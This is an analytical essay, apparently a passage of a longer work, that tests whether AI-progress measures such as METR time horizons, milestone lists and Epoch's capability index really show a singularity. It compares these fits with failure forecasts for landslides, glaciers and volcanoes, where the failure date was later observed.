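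The forecasters defended faster-than-exponential growth mainly on conceptual grounds. They argued that a system that can complete a month-long project already has most of the general skills needed for a two-month project, such as planning and correcting its own mistakes, so each doubling should be easier than the last. They also argued that an AI system better than people at everything should have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Ord's point about feedback applies to both arguments, because the doublings would have to become arbitrarily short. With these figures, every doubling after the first 28 takes less than a week.

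tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 had an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes. Another commenter noted that the accelerating line in *AI 2027* was at four hours for the end of 2025, and doubted that any system would get there in time. METR's figure for Opus 4.5 was about 42 minutes, and even Opus 4.6, in February 2026, reached only about 70, so the line was too high by a factor of more than three. This refutes the line as drawn, but a slower start with the same 10 per cent shrinkage would also end in a singularity, at a later date.

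### Whether a time horizon can be infinite

In METR's formula, the horizon h can become infinite only if the success rate stops falling as tasks get longer and stays at 50 per cent or more. The *AI 2027* forecasters recognised this difficulty. METR grades AI systems on their absolute success rate, and people also do worse on longer tasks in its tests, so a system could outperform people at every task length and still have a finite horizon.

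One of the forecasters later guessed, without much confidence, that a sufficiently advanced system would have an infinite horizon after all on an ideal collection with no faulty or ambiguous tasks. A critic answered that any practical system has some small chance of error. If it succeeds at 99 per cent of million-year tasks, it must do worse on ten-million-year tasks, even if each is only ten of the shorter tasks in a row. (Ten independent successes would have a probability of about 90 per cent.) The forecaster called this the main argument against a singularity, but found it hard to believe that the best possible AI would almost always fail at tasks of some very great length.

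The critic seems to be right about the formula, but a METR researcher noted that it is only a convenience. METR chose the curve because it fitted the data, and would switch to one that better captured how much work an AI system could do before a person had to step in. Whether the time horizon can diverge therefore depends partly on a definition that METR can change.

A different definition has already produced a divergence. The post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI systems with METR's human test-takers instead of with a fixed success rate. The human-relative horizon is the task length up to which the AI system is more reliable than they are. On a plot of the log-odds of success against log t, METR's curves for people and for an AI system are both straight lines, and the new horizon is where they cross:

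log₂ H = (a − A) / (b − B)

Here a and b are the height and downward slope of the AI system's line, and A and B are those of the line for people. When the slopes become equal, the lines are parallel and H is infinite.

The human slope is 0.38. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025, has a slope of 0.58 and a human-relative horizon of 440 minutes. Opus 4.5, released days later, has a slope of 0.40 and a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. Before that result, a hyperbola with a singularity on 2 September 2026 fitted the series better than an exponential, with a weight of 0.99 against 0.01.

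A measured series shot up towards infinity nine months before its predicted date, and nothing special happened. The author warned against reading much into the figure. People completed only about 22 per cent of 16-hour tasks, and METR thinks that its test-takers had too little incentive to finish the long ones. If better motivated people could complete half of the 16-hour tasks, Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of 36 minutes, slightly shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, and the singularity would move to 28 December 2026. If they could complete 80 per cent, it would move to 16 April 2027.

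The formula also implies a different law from the plain hyperbola in the fit. If the gap between the slopes closes at a steady rate, log H is proportional to 1/(t_c − t), so H is the exponential of a hyperbola, the law that Johansen and Sornette used for share prices. The high weight for a plain hyperbola is therefore evidence that the series accelerated, but only weak evidence for the date t_c.

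### Measuring ability with human time

Even METR's usual horizon depends on how difficulty changes with task length. METR's model assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian instead allowed any rising curve and estimated it from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Their curve is close to straight over most of its length but almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both appear as tenfold gains on METR's chart.

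Nguyen and Fithian tested their two models on families of tasks they had held back. Both models predicted success better than the older method on all 12 measures, mostly because they gave better estimates for systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance. They also found that repeated attempts add less information than METR's model assumes. If attempts were independent, a system would get the same result on every attempt at a task about 60 per cent of the time, but this happened 83 per cent of the time.

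They do not challenge the exponential trend. When they plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it to human time, and rescaled the result, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons (R² of 0.996). They worry that longer tasks may not follow the same roughly straight relation, and that the curve could become unusually flat or steep beyond a day.

This matters for a singularity test because the time horizon can diverge even if ability rises at a constant pace. Suppose that the difficulty of a task of t hours is 1 − 1/t. It is 0 for a one-hour task, 0.5 for a two-hour task and 0.9 for a ten-hour task, and never reaches 1. If an AI system's ability rises steadily from 0 to 1 over five years, its horizon after y years is 5/(5 − y) hours, a hyperbola that goes to infinity at five years. The horizon accelerates only because difficulty flattens as tasks get longer.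 The forecasters' argument about general skills amounts to a claim that difficulty does flatten this way. That is possible, but the data can't show whether it does so at lengths METR has not tested. If difficulty steepened instead, the horizon could look exponential even while ability accelerated.

Errors in the human times do less harm if they are the same for every system, because multiplying all horizons by a constant changes C in the power law but not q or t_c. The disputes about the 80 per cent horizon are partly about such a constant factor. For Opus 4.5, METR's estimate is 42 minutes, while Moss's model gives about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and about 5 minutes for one picked at random. METR's statisticians disputed the 5-minute figure, and one of them had used his own Bayesian model to obtain 80 per cent horizons about twice as high as METR's.

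ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in how long the tasks take people through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raises them by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the doubling time.

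### The end of the scale

Errors that grow with task length matter most for a divergence, and METR's errors become much larger near the top of its range. Alexander Barry of METR examined these errors in March in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). At the time, Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon and METR's collection contained no task longer than 30 hours.

He first describes a mistake that METR had just corrected. A penalty term in the fitting program had made every success curve slightly too shallow. This lowered the horizons of weak systems and raised those of strong ones, so it exaggerated growth. Removing it cut recent horizons by up to 20 per cent.

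Shallow curves can also arise without any mistake. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed at very easy tasks, and under METR's formula such failures are nearly impossible for so strong a system. These failures flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

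A few tasks can have just as large an effect. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published reduces the horizon of Opus 4.6 from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of this drop comes from a few research-engineering tasks at which the model did unusually well. At a doubling time of 89 days, the difference equals about two months of progress. Noise in the task lengths also biases the horizon upward, because the tasks rated longest tend to have overestimated lengths. Barry's rough correction for this lowers the horizon by 25 to 40 per cent, though he is very unsure of it. Most of his alternatives reduce the latest horizons more than the earlier ones, so they would flatten the end of the curve, where a power law and an exponential differ most.

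METR's tasks cannot measure time horizons longer than the tasks themselves. METR has described the collection as nearly saturated since its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May, it warned on its chart page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. If an AI system passed every attempt at every task, its fitted horizon could be anything from 30 hours to infinity, as long as the success curve was steep enough, so the results could not distinguish a true horizon of 100 hours from an unlimited one.

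The test therefore stops working long before a singularity. On the curve with q = 3, the horizon passes 16 hours in mid-March 2026, eight months before the singularity. It is then doubling every eight weeks, which an analyst could equally well read as a new, faster exponential. Following the curve until a month before its singularity would require tasks that take a skilled person about four years. METR could not time anyone on them in advance and would have to estimate their length, and Barry found that about one estimate in five is wrong by a factor of more than four.

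The tasks that METR added in November extend the range, but they can fill in the missing months only if METR also tests the older systems on them. Some of the new tasks are open-ended and require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI systems designed for them to be useful, and that the systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If progress differs this much between kinds of task, the time horizon of a mixed collection will depend on the mixture, and changing the mixture can change the shape of the curve.

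### Horizons on real work

Companies that use AI systems for their own research have tasks of every length and do not need to invent them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses records of such tasks to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI systems can do on real work, and that the gap is widening. He writes that the horizon at 80 per cent success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

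The figures for lower success rates support his view less clearly. From March to October, OpenAI's estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's curve through the two values for each month gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The doubling time is therefore roughly five months, not much longer than METR's, although both horizons are far below the 16 hours of Mythos Preview. The calculation is rough because both horizons are near or below two hours, the lower end of the task lengths used, and two dates are too few to show whether growth is accelerating.

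The feedback that a power law requires may nevertheless have begun. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes an 11-week investigation in which METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the increase to AI. If so, better AI systems are speeding up AI research, as in the feedback equation. But the date of a singularity depends on how the next rise in the growth rate compares with this one, which can't be estimated from a single rise.

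## Milestone lists, AI metrics and capability indices

Head counts and time horizons have units that predate the search for a singularity. Some other series lack such a unit and depend on their compilers' decisions, any of which can make a singularity appear in the data or disappear from it. Compilers have to decide which events count as turning points in history, which AI metrics to keep, or how far apart the scores lie when many benchmarks are merged into one index.

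### Turning points since the Milky Way

Kurzweil's 2005 book plots the time from each major event to the next. These intervals keep getting shorter, which Kurzweil called exponential acceleration. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took the reciprocal of each interval to get the number of events per year, then fitted a power law to these rates.

Kurzweil had taken these 27 milestones from Theodore Modis, who counted back from the year 2000. They start with the first stars of the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, and include the first mammals (210 million years), agriculture (11,000), the industrial revolution (225) and the internet (5). The best fit is

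y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

with an R² of 0.9989. Korotayev then used a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, which has 20 entries from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. This gave

y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01

with an R² of 0.9991. Both exponents are close to the 0.99 of the 1960 population equation, and both dates are close to 2026.87.

An R² of 0.999 is weaker evidence here than it seems. The rates in Modis's list span eight orders of magnitude, so a typical error of 20 per cent barely lowers R². The wait after an event is also part of the time between that event and the present, so the two are bound to be related. Even 27 dates picked at random along a logarithmic timeline of the same length would typically give an R² of about 0.97. Refitting Modis's dates reproduces Korotayev's equation, but a profile likelihood gives a 95 per cent interval for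 t_c of roughly 2005 to 2070.

The more basic objection is that people know the recent past in finer detail than the distant past. Suppose that the number of events per year that a compiler thinks worth listing is proportional to 1/age, where age means years before the present. The list then has equally many events between 100 and 200 years ago as between 100 million and 200 million years ago. If it has one for each halving of the age, a compiler in 2000 would list events from 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years ago. The wait after each event is half its age, so the rate is

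y = 2 / (2000 − t)

On logarithmic axes, this example is a straight line with an exponent of 1, and the singularity falls in the year the compiler wrote the list. The scale and exponent nearly match Korotayev's, even though only the compiler's interest accelerated in the example.

The date fitted to Modis's list is 2029 rather than 2000, but a little caution by Modis in choosing recent events would explain the difference. He lists nothing between 1950 and 1995, perhaps because it takes time to see which events matter. Events 25 and 12 years before 2000 would have continued the halving. Leaving them out lengthens the last gap between events and moves the fitted date past 2000.

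Settling whether the acceleration is real would take lists compiled at different times. Dropping recent entries from the list isn't enough, because the remaining entries still reflect the outlook of someone writing around 2000. A list from 1900 should also point to about 2029 if history follows the hyperbola, but to the early twentieth century if the pattern comes from memory. The few older results are ambiguous. According to Korotayev, in 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated two singularity dates, 1921 and 2025. In 2003, Panov applied his own method to his list and got 2004.

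Korotayev once shared the usual doubts, and he still criticizes how Modis and Panov selected, described and dated their milestones. But he was persuaded because the two, working independently in Geneva and Moscow, had produced almost the same equation. They had no sources in common, and only one milestone, the origin of life, has more or less the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten entries and Panov has seven, and the two sets have little in common.

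The lack of overlap between the two lists rules out copying, but both compilers could still have the same habits in choosing events. It also counts against the conclusion, because if evolution had advanced in a definite series of jumps, two careful observers should have found many of the same ones. When they choose different events and still arrive at the same spacing, the spacing more likely comes from how people choose.

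Korotayev offers a mechanism for the human part of the record. Calculations by Alexey Fomin suggest that world population grew by about the same factor, 2.5 to 2.8, between each of Panov's milestones and the next. Hyperbolic growth multiplies a population by 2.7 whenever the time left before the singularity shrinks by a factor of 2.7, so the waits between milestones should shrink by that factor too. This would explain why the dates agree with the 1960 forecast. But it also means that the milestones partly duplicate the population record, and the mechanism doesn't explain the part of the record before humans.

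The fit to Modis's list implies further milestones in about 2011, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each comparable with the industrial revolution. The list has no rule for how important an event must be, so one could easily name four candidates, and the list can't fail an out-of-sample test. Korotayev himself doesn't expect a singularity. He thinks that the pace of change began to slow in the 1970s, along with population growth, and that the fitted date marks a turning point towards slower development.

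### One peak among five metrics

In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking post of February 2026, Pedersen chose five measures of AI progress:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys from a language model
- the time between major model releases
- the number of papers in the past year about "emergent" behaviour in AI
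- the share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot

He rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1 and fitted

x = k / (t_c − t) + c

with a separate k and c for every series but one shared t_c. He ruled out exponentials from the start, on the grounds that they never reach infinity.

The best shared date turned out to be whichever one was last on the search grid. The algebra shows why. With s for the time since the middle of the record and T for the time from there to the singularity, the curve is

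x = constant + (k/T²)(s + s²/T + s³/T² + …)

As T grows, the squared and higher-order terms fade and k can grow to keep the slope the same, so a hyperbola with a free constant approaches a straight line. (With a free exponent instead of the constant, it approaches an exponential.) Most of the five series looked straight or bent downwards, so moving the singularity further away always improved the total fit.

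Pedersen recognised that such a date is only the edge of the grid, which people often fail to check in more serious fits. He then counted a series only if its R² peaked at a finite date and fell after it. Only the series for papers on emergence passed, with its peak on a Tuesday in 2034. Removing that series moved the date back to the edge of the grid, while removing any other had no effect. A reader later found three wrong MMLU scores, but correcting them didn't change the date by even a millisecond. Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them accelerated.

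The rule catches the search-boundary problem, but noise can easily satisfy it. If a series is really a straight line with random errors, it will bend slightly upwards about half the time, and any upward bend gives R² a peak at a finite date. Copilot's share has only two data points, which a hyperbola can fit perfectly whatever its singularity date, so only four series could show a peak. If all four were straight lines with independent errors, the chance of at least one peak would be 15 in 16. A peak should therefore count only if the hyperbola fits better than the straight line by more than chance would explain, and the threshold should be stricter because four series are tested. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent requires a threshold of about 1.3 per cent for each series.

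A series that passes may still be exponential, since an exponential also bends upwards. If Pedersen's curve is fitted to exponential data, matching the squared terms in the two curves' Taylor expansions puts the false singularity about 2/g years after the middle of the record, where g is the growth rate. For steady growth of 20 per cent a year, that is ten years. A fair test would compare Pedersen's curve with an exponential plus a constant, which has the same number of parameters. He compared it only with a straight line, so the result for the papers shows at most some acceleration, which one would expect while a research topic is becoming fashionable.

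The four series that look straight are weak evidence that machines are improving at a constant rate. Pedersen took the logarithm of tokens per dollar because one cheap model would otherwise have dominated the fit, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth.

MMLU scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so they can't diverge and must flatten even if models keep improving. By early 2025 the leading models already scored about 90 per cent. The share of code written by Copilot has the same ceiling.

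An analyst can remove such a ceiling by changing the measure. Suppose a score rises from 90 per cent by 2 points a year. The number of questions per mistake is initially 10, then 12.5 after one year, 25 after three, 50 after four and infinite after five. This is an exact hyperbola, produced by dividing 1 by an error rate that falls in a straight line. Ord's example of the time between failures has the same property. The score and the number of questions per mistake come from the same data, so the analyst has to choose between them based on what they want to know.

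### A scale built from benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was designed to get around these ceilings. When models reach the top of one benchmark, harder benchmarks take over, and models tested on both link the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

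score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

With α = 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent, a model one unit better scores 73 per cent, and a model two units better scores 88 per cent. A computer program finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The paper used 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks. The calculation does not use release dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

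However, the scores do not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every C and D, or doubling every C and D while halving every α, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

This makes percentage growth meaningless. The step between those two models is 15 per cent on the public index, but 46 per cent on the paper's scale, where they score 1.81 and 2.65. Estimating the feedback exponent by plotting the growth rate against the level would therefore give a different exponent on each scale. An analyst can avoid this by adding a free constant to the power law, as Pedersen did, because shifting or stretching the scale then leaves both q and t_c unchanged.

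The spacing of the scores is a harder problem. The benchmark results mostly determine which models are better, while the S-shaped formula determines by how much. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. The time horizon is an example. Ho and colleagues found that

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

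fits METR's results with an R² of 0.85. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so a straight line in C corresponds to a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year.

Another change of scale produces a singularity. The next table starts from GPT-5's score and assumes steady growth of 14 points a year. The value in the third column doubles with every 5-point rise in the score, as METR's time horizon roughly did when the index was launched. The last column is 50 divided by the number of points left to reach 200, so it grows without limit as the score approaches 200.

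| Date | ECI | Doubling every 5 points | 50 / (200 − ECI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 150 | 1 | 1 |
| August 2026 | 164 | 7 | 1.4 |
| August 2027 | 178 | 49 | 2.3 |
| August 2028 | 192 | 340 | 6.3 |
| March 2029 | 200 | 1,000 | infinite |

All the columns rank the models in the same order, but one is a straight line, one an exponential and one a hyperbola. The 200 is arbitrary, and choosing 250 would move the singularity to 2032. Such a measure would make sense only if some score marked a real limit, such as the ability to do every task that people can do. The ECI has no maximum, and nobody knows what score would correspond to that ability.

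The scale is least certain at the top. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are. If a model answered every question correctly, its best-fitting capability would be infinite without the fitting program's penalty on large values.

### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests for a change of pace among the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. The researchers fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, and found that 8 April 2024 fit best. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 afterwards, and resampling the data gave a speed-up of between 1.3-fold and 3.1-fold. Two lines had a lower AIC and BIC than one, but the analysis didn't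 compare them with a smooth curve.

A hyperbola could produce the same two rates. If x = c + k/(t_c − t), and r is the ratio of the average yearly gains before and after some date, then

t_c = end of the record + (length of the record) / (r − 1)

wherever the dividing date falls. With a four-year record and r = 1.85, the singularity comes in the second half of 2030. The range for r stretches this from late 2027 to 2039.

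Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did include such a curve. It compares eight shapes, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola with a constant, by fitting each to the early data and measuring its errors over the next six months. It does this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a machine-learning test. Across the first three, two separate lines described the data best, one for models trained to reason step by step and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several curves that bend upwards also did well. On the WeirdML index, a single line did best.

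As with training compute, the pace after the break distinguishes the two explanations, because only a hyperbola requires that pace to keep rising. In Epoch AI figures downloaded on 1 September 2026, the record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The hyperbola that diverges in 2030 requires the second rate to be about 40 per cent higher than the first, which would have put the record at about 168 in June. The actual score was 162.5, and the upper end of its 90 per cent interval was 165.8.

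The index supports a change from one steady pace to a faster one. In terms of time horizons, that is a slow exponential followed by a faster one, with no singularity. This doesn't exclude every hyperbola, because one with a later t_c would bend less.

Even the change of pace depends partly on the scale. If each point below about 127 counted as 1.85 points, the break would disappear and the whole record would be nearly a straight line. The older benchmarks would then no longer follow the assumed S-curve, which is some reason to prefer the original scale. But many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which the newer models were trained to do. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results a computer cannot easily check.

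The result also depends on which models are included. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed uses Anthropic's own version of the index, according to the website Globaia, and includes unreleased models. Epoch AI's public figures also show a speed-up, with Anthropic's best score rising by 13.5 points a year from October 2024 to September 2025, then by 22 a year until June 2026. Putting those two rates into the formula gives a singularity in late 2028. But Anthropic began that period behind OpenAI and was catching up, and the record for all companies together, over almost the same months, gives no date.

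## Landslides, eruptions and market crashes, where the end was observed

The dates of rock slope collapses, volcanic eruptions and share price crashes are known afterwards. Researchers have fitted power-law divergences to measurements taken before well over a hundred such events, so we can compare the fitted singularity times with the actual dates.

### The failure forecast method

In 1988 the volcanologist Barry Voight proposed a law for materials that are about to fail. Let v be the rate of some warning signal, such as the speed of a sliding slope or the number of earthquakes a day under a volcano. Then

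dv/dt = A v^α

where A and α are constants. This is the general feedback equation again, with v as the candidate quantity and δ = α − 1. The feedback is mechanical. When a crack grows, the intact rock around it has to carry more load, so it cracks faster.

For any α above 1, v in the formula goes to infinity at a definite time. If α is above 2, the slope has moved only a finite distance by then. A real slope breaks away and falls at about that time.

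If α = 2, v grows hyperbolically and 1/v falls linearly with time. The simplest form of the failure forecast method fits a straight line to 1/v against time and takes the date where the line reaches zero as the time of failure.

A hanging glacier on the Grandes Jorasses, in the Italian Alps, shows how this works. About 105,000 cubic metres of ice broke off on 23 and 29 September 2014, while a robotic surveying instrument was tracking reflectors on the ice to within about a centimetre. Lei and Sornette (2025), in *Unified failure model for landslides, rockbursts, glaciers, and volcanoes*, fitted the movement before the first break-off with

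distance in metres = 48.46 − 2.66 (t_c − t)^0.34

where time is in days. The fitted t_c matched the actual date to two decimal places. Differentiating gives a speed of 0.90/(t_c − t)^0.66 metres a day. The next table is calculated from this smooth curve, and its last column extends a straight line through 1/v in that row and the row above.

| Days before break-off | Speed (cm a day) | 1/v (days per metre) | Line meets zero |
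|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 10.4 | |
| 20 | 13 | 8.0 | 13 days late |
| 10 | 20 | 5.1 | 7 days late |
| 5 | 31 | 3.2 | 4 days late |
| 1 | 90 | 1.1 | 1 day late |

The curve has α = 2.5, so 1/v bends downwards and the straight line always gives too late a date, which is dangerous for anyone living below. Plotting v^(−1.5) instead would give the right date from any two points, but this requires knowing α in advance. Across all their events, Lei and Sornette found values of α concentrated around 1.7, with many well above 2, and they advise caution about assuming α = 2.

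Hao, Liu and colleagues (2016) avoid choosing an exponent in *A relation to predict the failure of materials* by dividing the speed by the acceleration. This gives (t_c − t)/q, which falls in a straight line to zero at t_c for every q. But the acceleration is calculated from differences between successive speeds, so it is much noisier than the speeds.

The glaciologists who monitored the glacier predicted its break-off about ten days ahead, in time for the local authorities to take precautions. But the glacier's acceleration was unusually smooth, and most slopes and volcanoes are less regular.

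### Counting earthquakes

With earthquakes, v is a count, and counts vary by chance. Suppose the expected count is four in an early week and 100 in a late one. If the analyst leaves out weeks without earthquakes, the inverse of the early count averages 0.33 instead of 0.25, with a typical scatter of 0.22. The inverse of the late count averages almost exactly 0.01, with a scatter of 0.001. Ordinary least squares gives the two points equal weight, although the early one is more than 200 times as noisy. The upward bias in the early point also makes the line steeper, which tends to make the forecast date earlier.

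Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011) made the first formal evaluation of the method in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, using simulated data, laboratory experiments on rock under constant load, and records from volcanoes. They found that the inverse-rate fit relied on wrong assumptions about the errors, so its forecasts were biased and imprecise. Fitting the power law directly to the counts, with an error model suited to counts, gave forecasts that converged more accurately on the time of failure.

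The usual error model for counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently, but it doesn't suit every volcano. *Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes* (2018) deals with earthquakes that come at nearly regular intervals, so their counts vary less than a Poisson model predicts. It also mentions a 2015 Bayesian study in which a bell curve described the event rates better.

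An early forecast is imprecise even with the right error model. Suppose an analyst starts counting 100 days before an eruption, and the expected rate is 20/(t_c − t) earthquakes a day. The rate rises from one every five days at the start to 20 a day when one day is left. The next table gives the smallest standard error in t_c that a well-behaved method could achieve, according to the usual large-sample formula for Poisson counts.

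| Days left | Earthquakes so far | Error if the exponent is known | Error if the exponent is fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28 | 22 days | 127 days |
| 10 | 46 | 6 days | 21 days |
| 5 | 60 | 2.5 days | 7 days |
| 1 | 92 | 10 hours | 21 hours |

When the analyst also has to fit the exponent, the error falls below the time left only about two days before the eruption. Knowing the exponent from earlier eruptions of the same volcano would make the forecast useful much sooner. More earthquakes would help too, but the error shrinks only with the square root of their number.

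Forecasts work better at some volcanoes than in this example. In *Real-time eruption forecasting using the material Failure Forecast Method*, Boué, Lesage and colleagues (2015) tested a Bayesian version of the method on explosions at Colima in Mexico, using only the data available at each moment. Where the earthquakes had accelerated in a single phase, the forecasts became accurate and reliable after about 80 per cent of the sequence. Sequences with several accelerations were harder to forecast.

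### Fits to 109 disasters

Lei and Sornette's 2025 paper has the largest collection of fits, covering 160 series of measurements from 49 landslides, 11 rockbursts (violent collapses in mines), 17 glacier break-offs and 32 eruptions. Slopes often move in bursts separated by shorter and shorter quiet spells, a pattern that Lei and Sornette also describe in *Log‐Periodic Power Law Singularities in Landslide Dynamics* (2025). They therefore compare a plain power law with one that includes log-periodic oscillations, the waves that Johansen and Sornette had added to their population curve.

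The curve with waves fitted better throughout. Its typical error was less than half that of the plain curve in 67.5 per cent of the series, and its fit was significantly better at the 5 per cent level in 91 per cent, according to a likelihood-ratio test. The test allows for the three extra parameters. However, the likelihoods treat every measurement as independent, even though a wet fortnight can keep a slope ahead of its trend for many days.

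The paper gives the errors in t_c for its four main examples. All the errors that are not zero are on the late side.

| Event | Interval between data points | Error, with waves | Error, plain power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veslemannen landslide, Norway, 2019 | 1 day | 0.1 days | 9 days |
| Mine roof, New South Wales, 2004 | 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 1 hour |
| Grandes Jorasses glacier, 2014 | 1 day | 0.0 days | 0.0 days |
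| Axial Seamount eruption, Pacific, 2011 | 1 week | 6 days | 323 days |

These fits were made after the event and use all the data up to the last measurement before the failure, so they are not forecasts. The curve with waves has an error shorter than one data interval in all four cases, so an analyst who assumed that failure would come before the next measurement was due would have been about as accurate. However, nobody could have known at the time which measurement would be the last. The plain power law's errors of 9 and 323 days are more informative, because they show how far off a fitted singularity time can be even when the record runs up to the event.

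The collection is also limited as a test of forecasting because it includes only slopes that collapsed and volcanoes that erupted. It can't show how often the same curve would fit an acceleration that wasn't followed by a collapse or eruption.

### Forecasts without the ending

A fairer test leaves the ending out of the model's data. *A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning* (Lei and Sornette, 2026) does this for three collapsed slopes, moving through each record step by step and using only the measurements available up to that point.

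At Preonzo in Switzerland, about 210,000 cubic metres of rock fell on 15 May 2012. The estimates of t_c were widely scattered in late April, began to cluster from 5 May, and agreed closely with the true date only on 14 May, though Lei and Sornette describe even that agreement as transient. At Veslemannen the estimates settled in the last few weeks. At Stampa in Norway they began to settle only on 28 or 29 June 2023, two or three days before the first of two collapses on 1 July.

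The early forecasts at Stampa also show that a narrow interval can be wrong. Some peaked sharply just after the date of analysis, and the peak moved later as time passed. Each forecast's spread came from refitting the curve to 20 artificial data sets, each made by reshuffling the misfits of the original curve. That procedure measures how far noise of the same kind could move t_c, but not whether the slope is following the curve.

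Lei and Sornette therefore base warnings on two signs other than t_c: a growing share of fast movements and the appearance of extreme speeds that don't fit the slope's usual pattern. They use t_c only to support a warning that these signs have already justified. At Preonzo, the authorities had evacuated people in time using a simple speed threshold.

Speed thresholds worked much less well at Veslemannen. Norwegian authorities issued 16 red alarms between 2014 and 2019, and people repeatedly left the danger zone, but the slope collapsed only after the last alarm. Using the singularity time instead would not have avoided false alarms entirely. In autumn 2018, and again around May 2019, its estimates briefly clustered tightly enough to reach the highest of Lei and Sornette's three states, but the slope did not collapse until September 2019.

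Some accelerations never end in failure. The La Clapière landslide in the French Alps sped up in the 1980s and then slowed down again. *Towards Landslide Predictions* compares it with Vaiont in Italy, where a mountainside slid into a reservoir in 1963, using a model of a block held back by friction. Depending on the friction, the block either accelerates to a singularity or speeds up for a while and then settles. The model classed Vaiont as unstable and La Clapière as stable, and it gave good estimates of the date of the Vaiont collapse from data ending up to 20 days earlier. This too was done in hindsight, but it shows that a mechanism can give a reason to expect one acceleration to stop and another to continue. *Spring-block friction model for landslides* (2024) derives a three-parameter formula from the same kind of friction law and applies it to Vaiont and to the Maoxian landslide in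 China.

Volcanoes also produce false alarms. In October 1983, after thousands of earthquakes, the authorities evacuated part of Pozzuoli, a town in the Campi Flegrei caldera near Naples, but no eruption followed. The ground began to rise again after 2005. In *First application of the failure forecast method to the GPS horizontal displacement*, Bevilacqua and Patra (2020) calculated failure times from the movements of eleven GPS stations between 2011 and 2020, but said that interpreting them as eruption dates was speculative.

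### Sealed forecasts at Axial Seamount

Researchers are testing whether they can forecast the next eruption of Axial Seamount, a volcano on the Pacific floor about 500 kilometres off Oregon. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (Lei, Sornette and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which began on 8 November 2025. A year later, the team had issued twelve forecasts. They keep each forecast secret and publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which would change if anyone altered a single character. After the eruption, they will release every file so readers can check the contents and dates. The twelfth forecast uses data up to 28 October 2026, when the volcano had not yet erupted.

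The design prevents the researchers from changing a forecast afterwards or publishing only the good ones. It still leaves them some freedom in judging the results, because they plan to define a successful forecast only after opening the files. Twelve forecasts of a single eruption also won't be twelve independent tests. If the first is wrong because the volcano isn't following the curve, the others will probably be wrong for the same reason.

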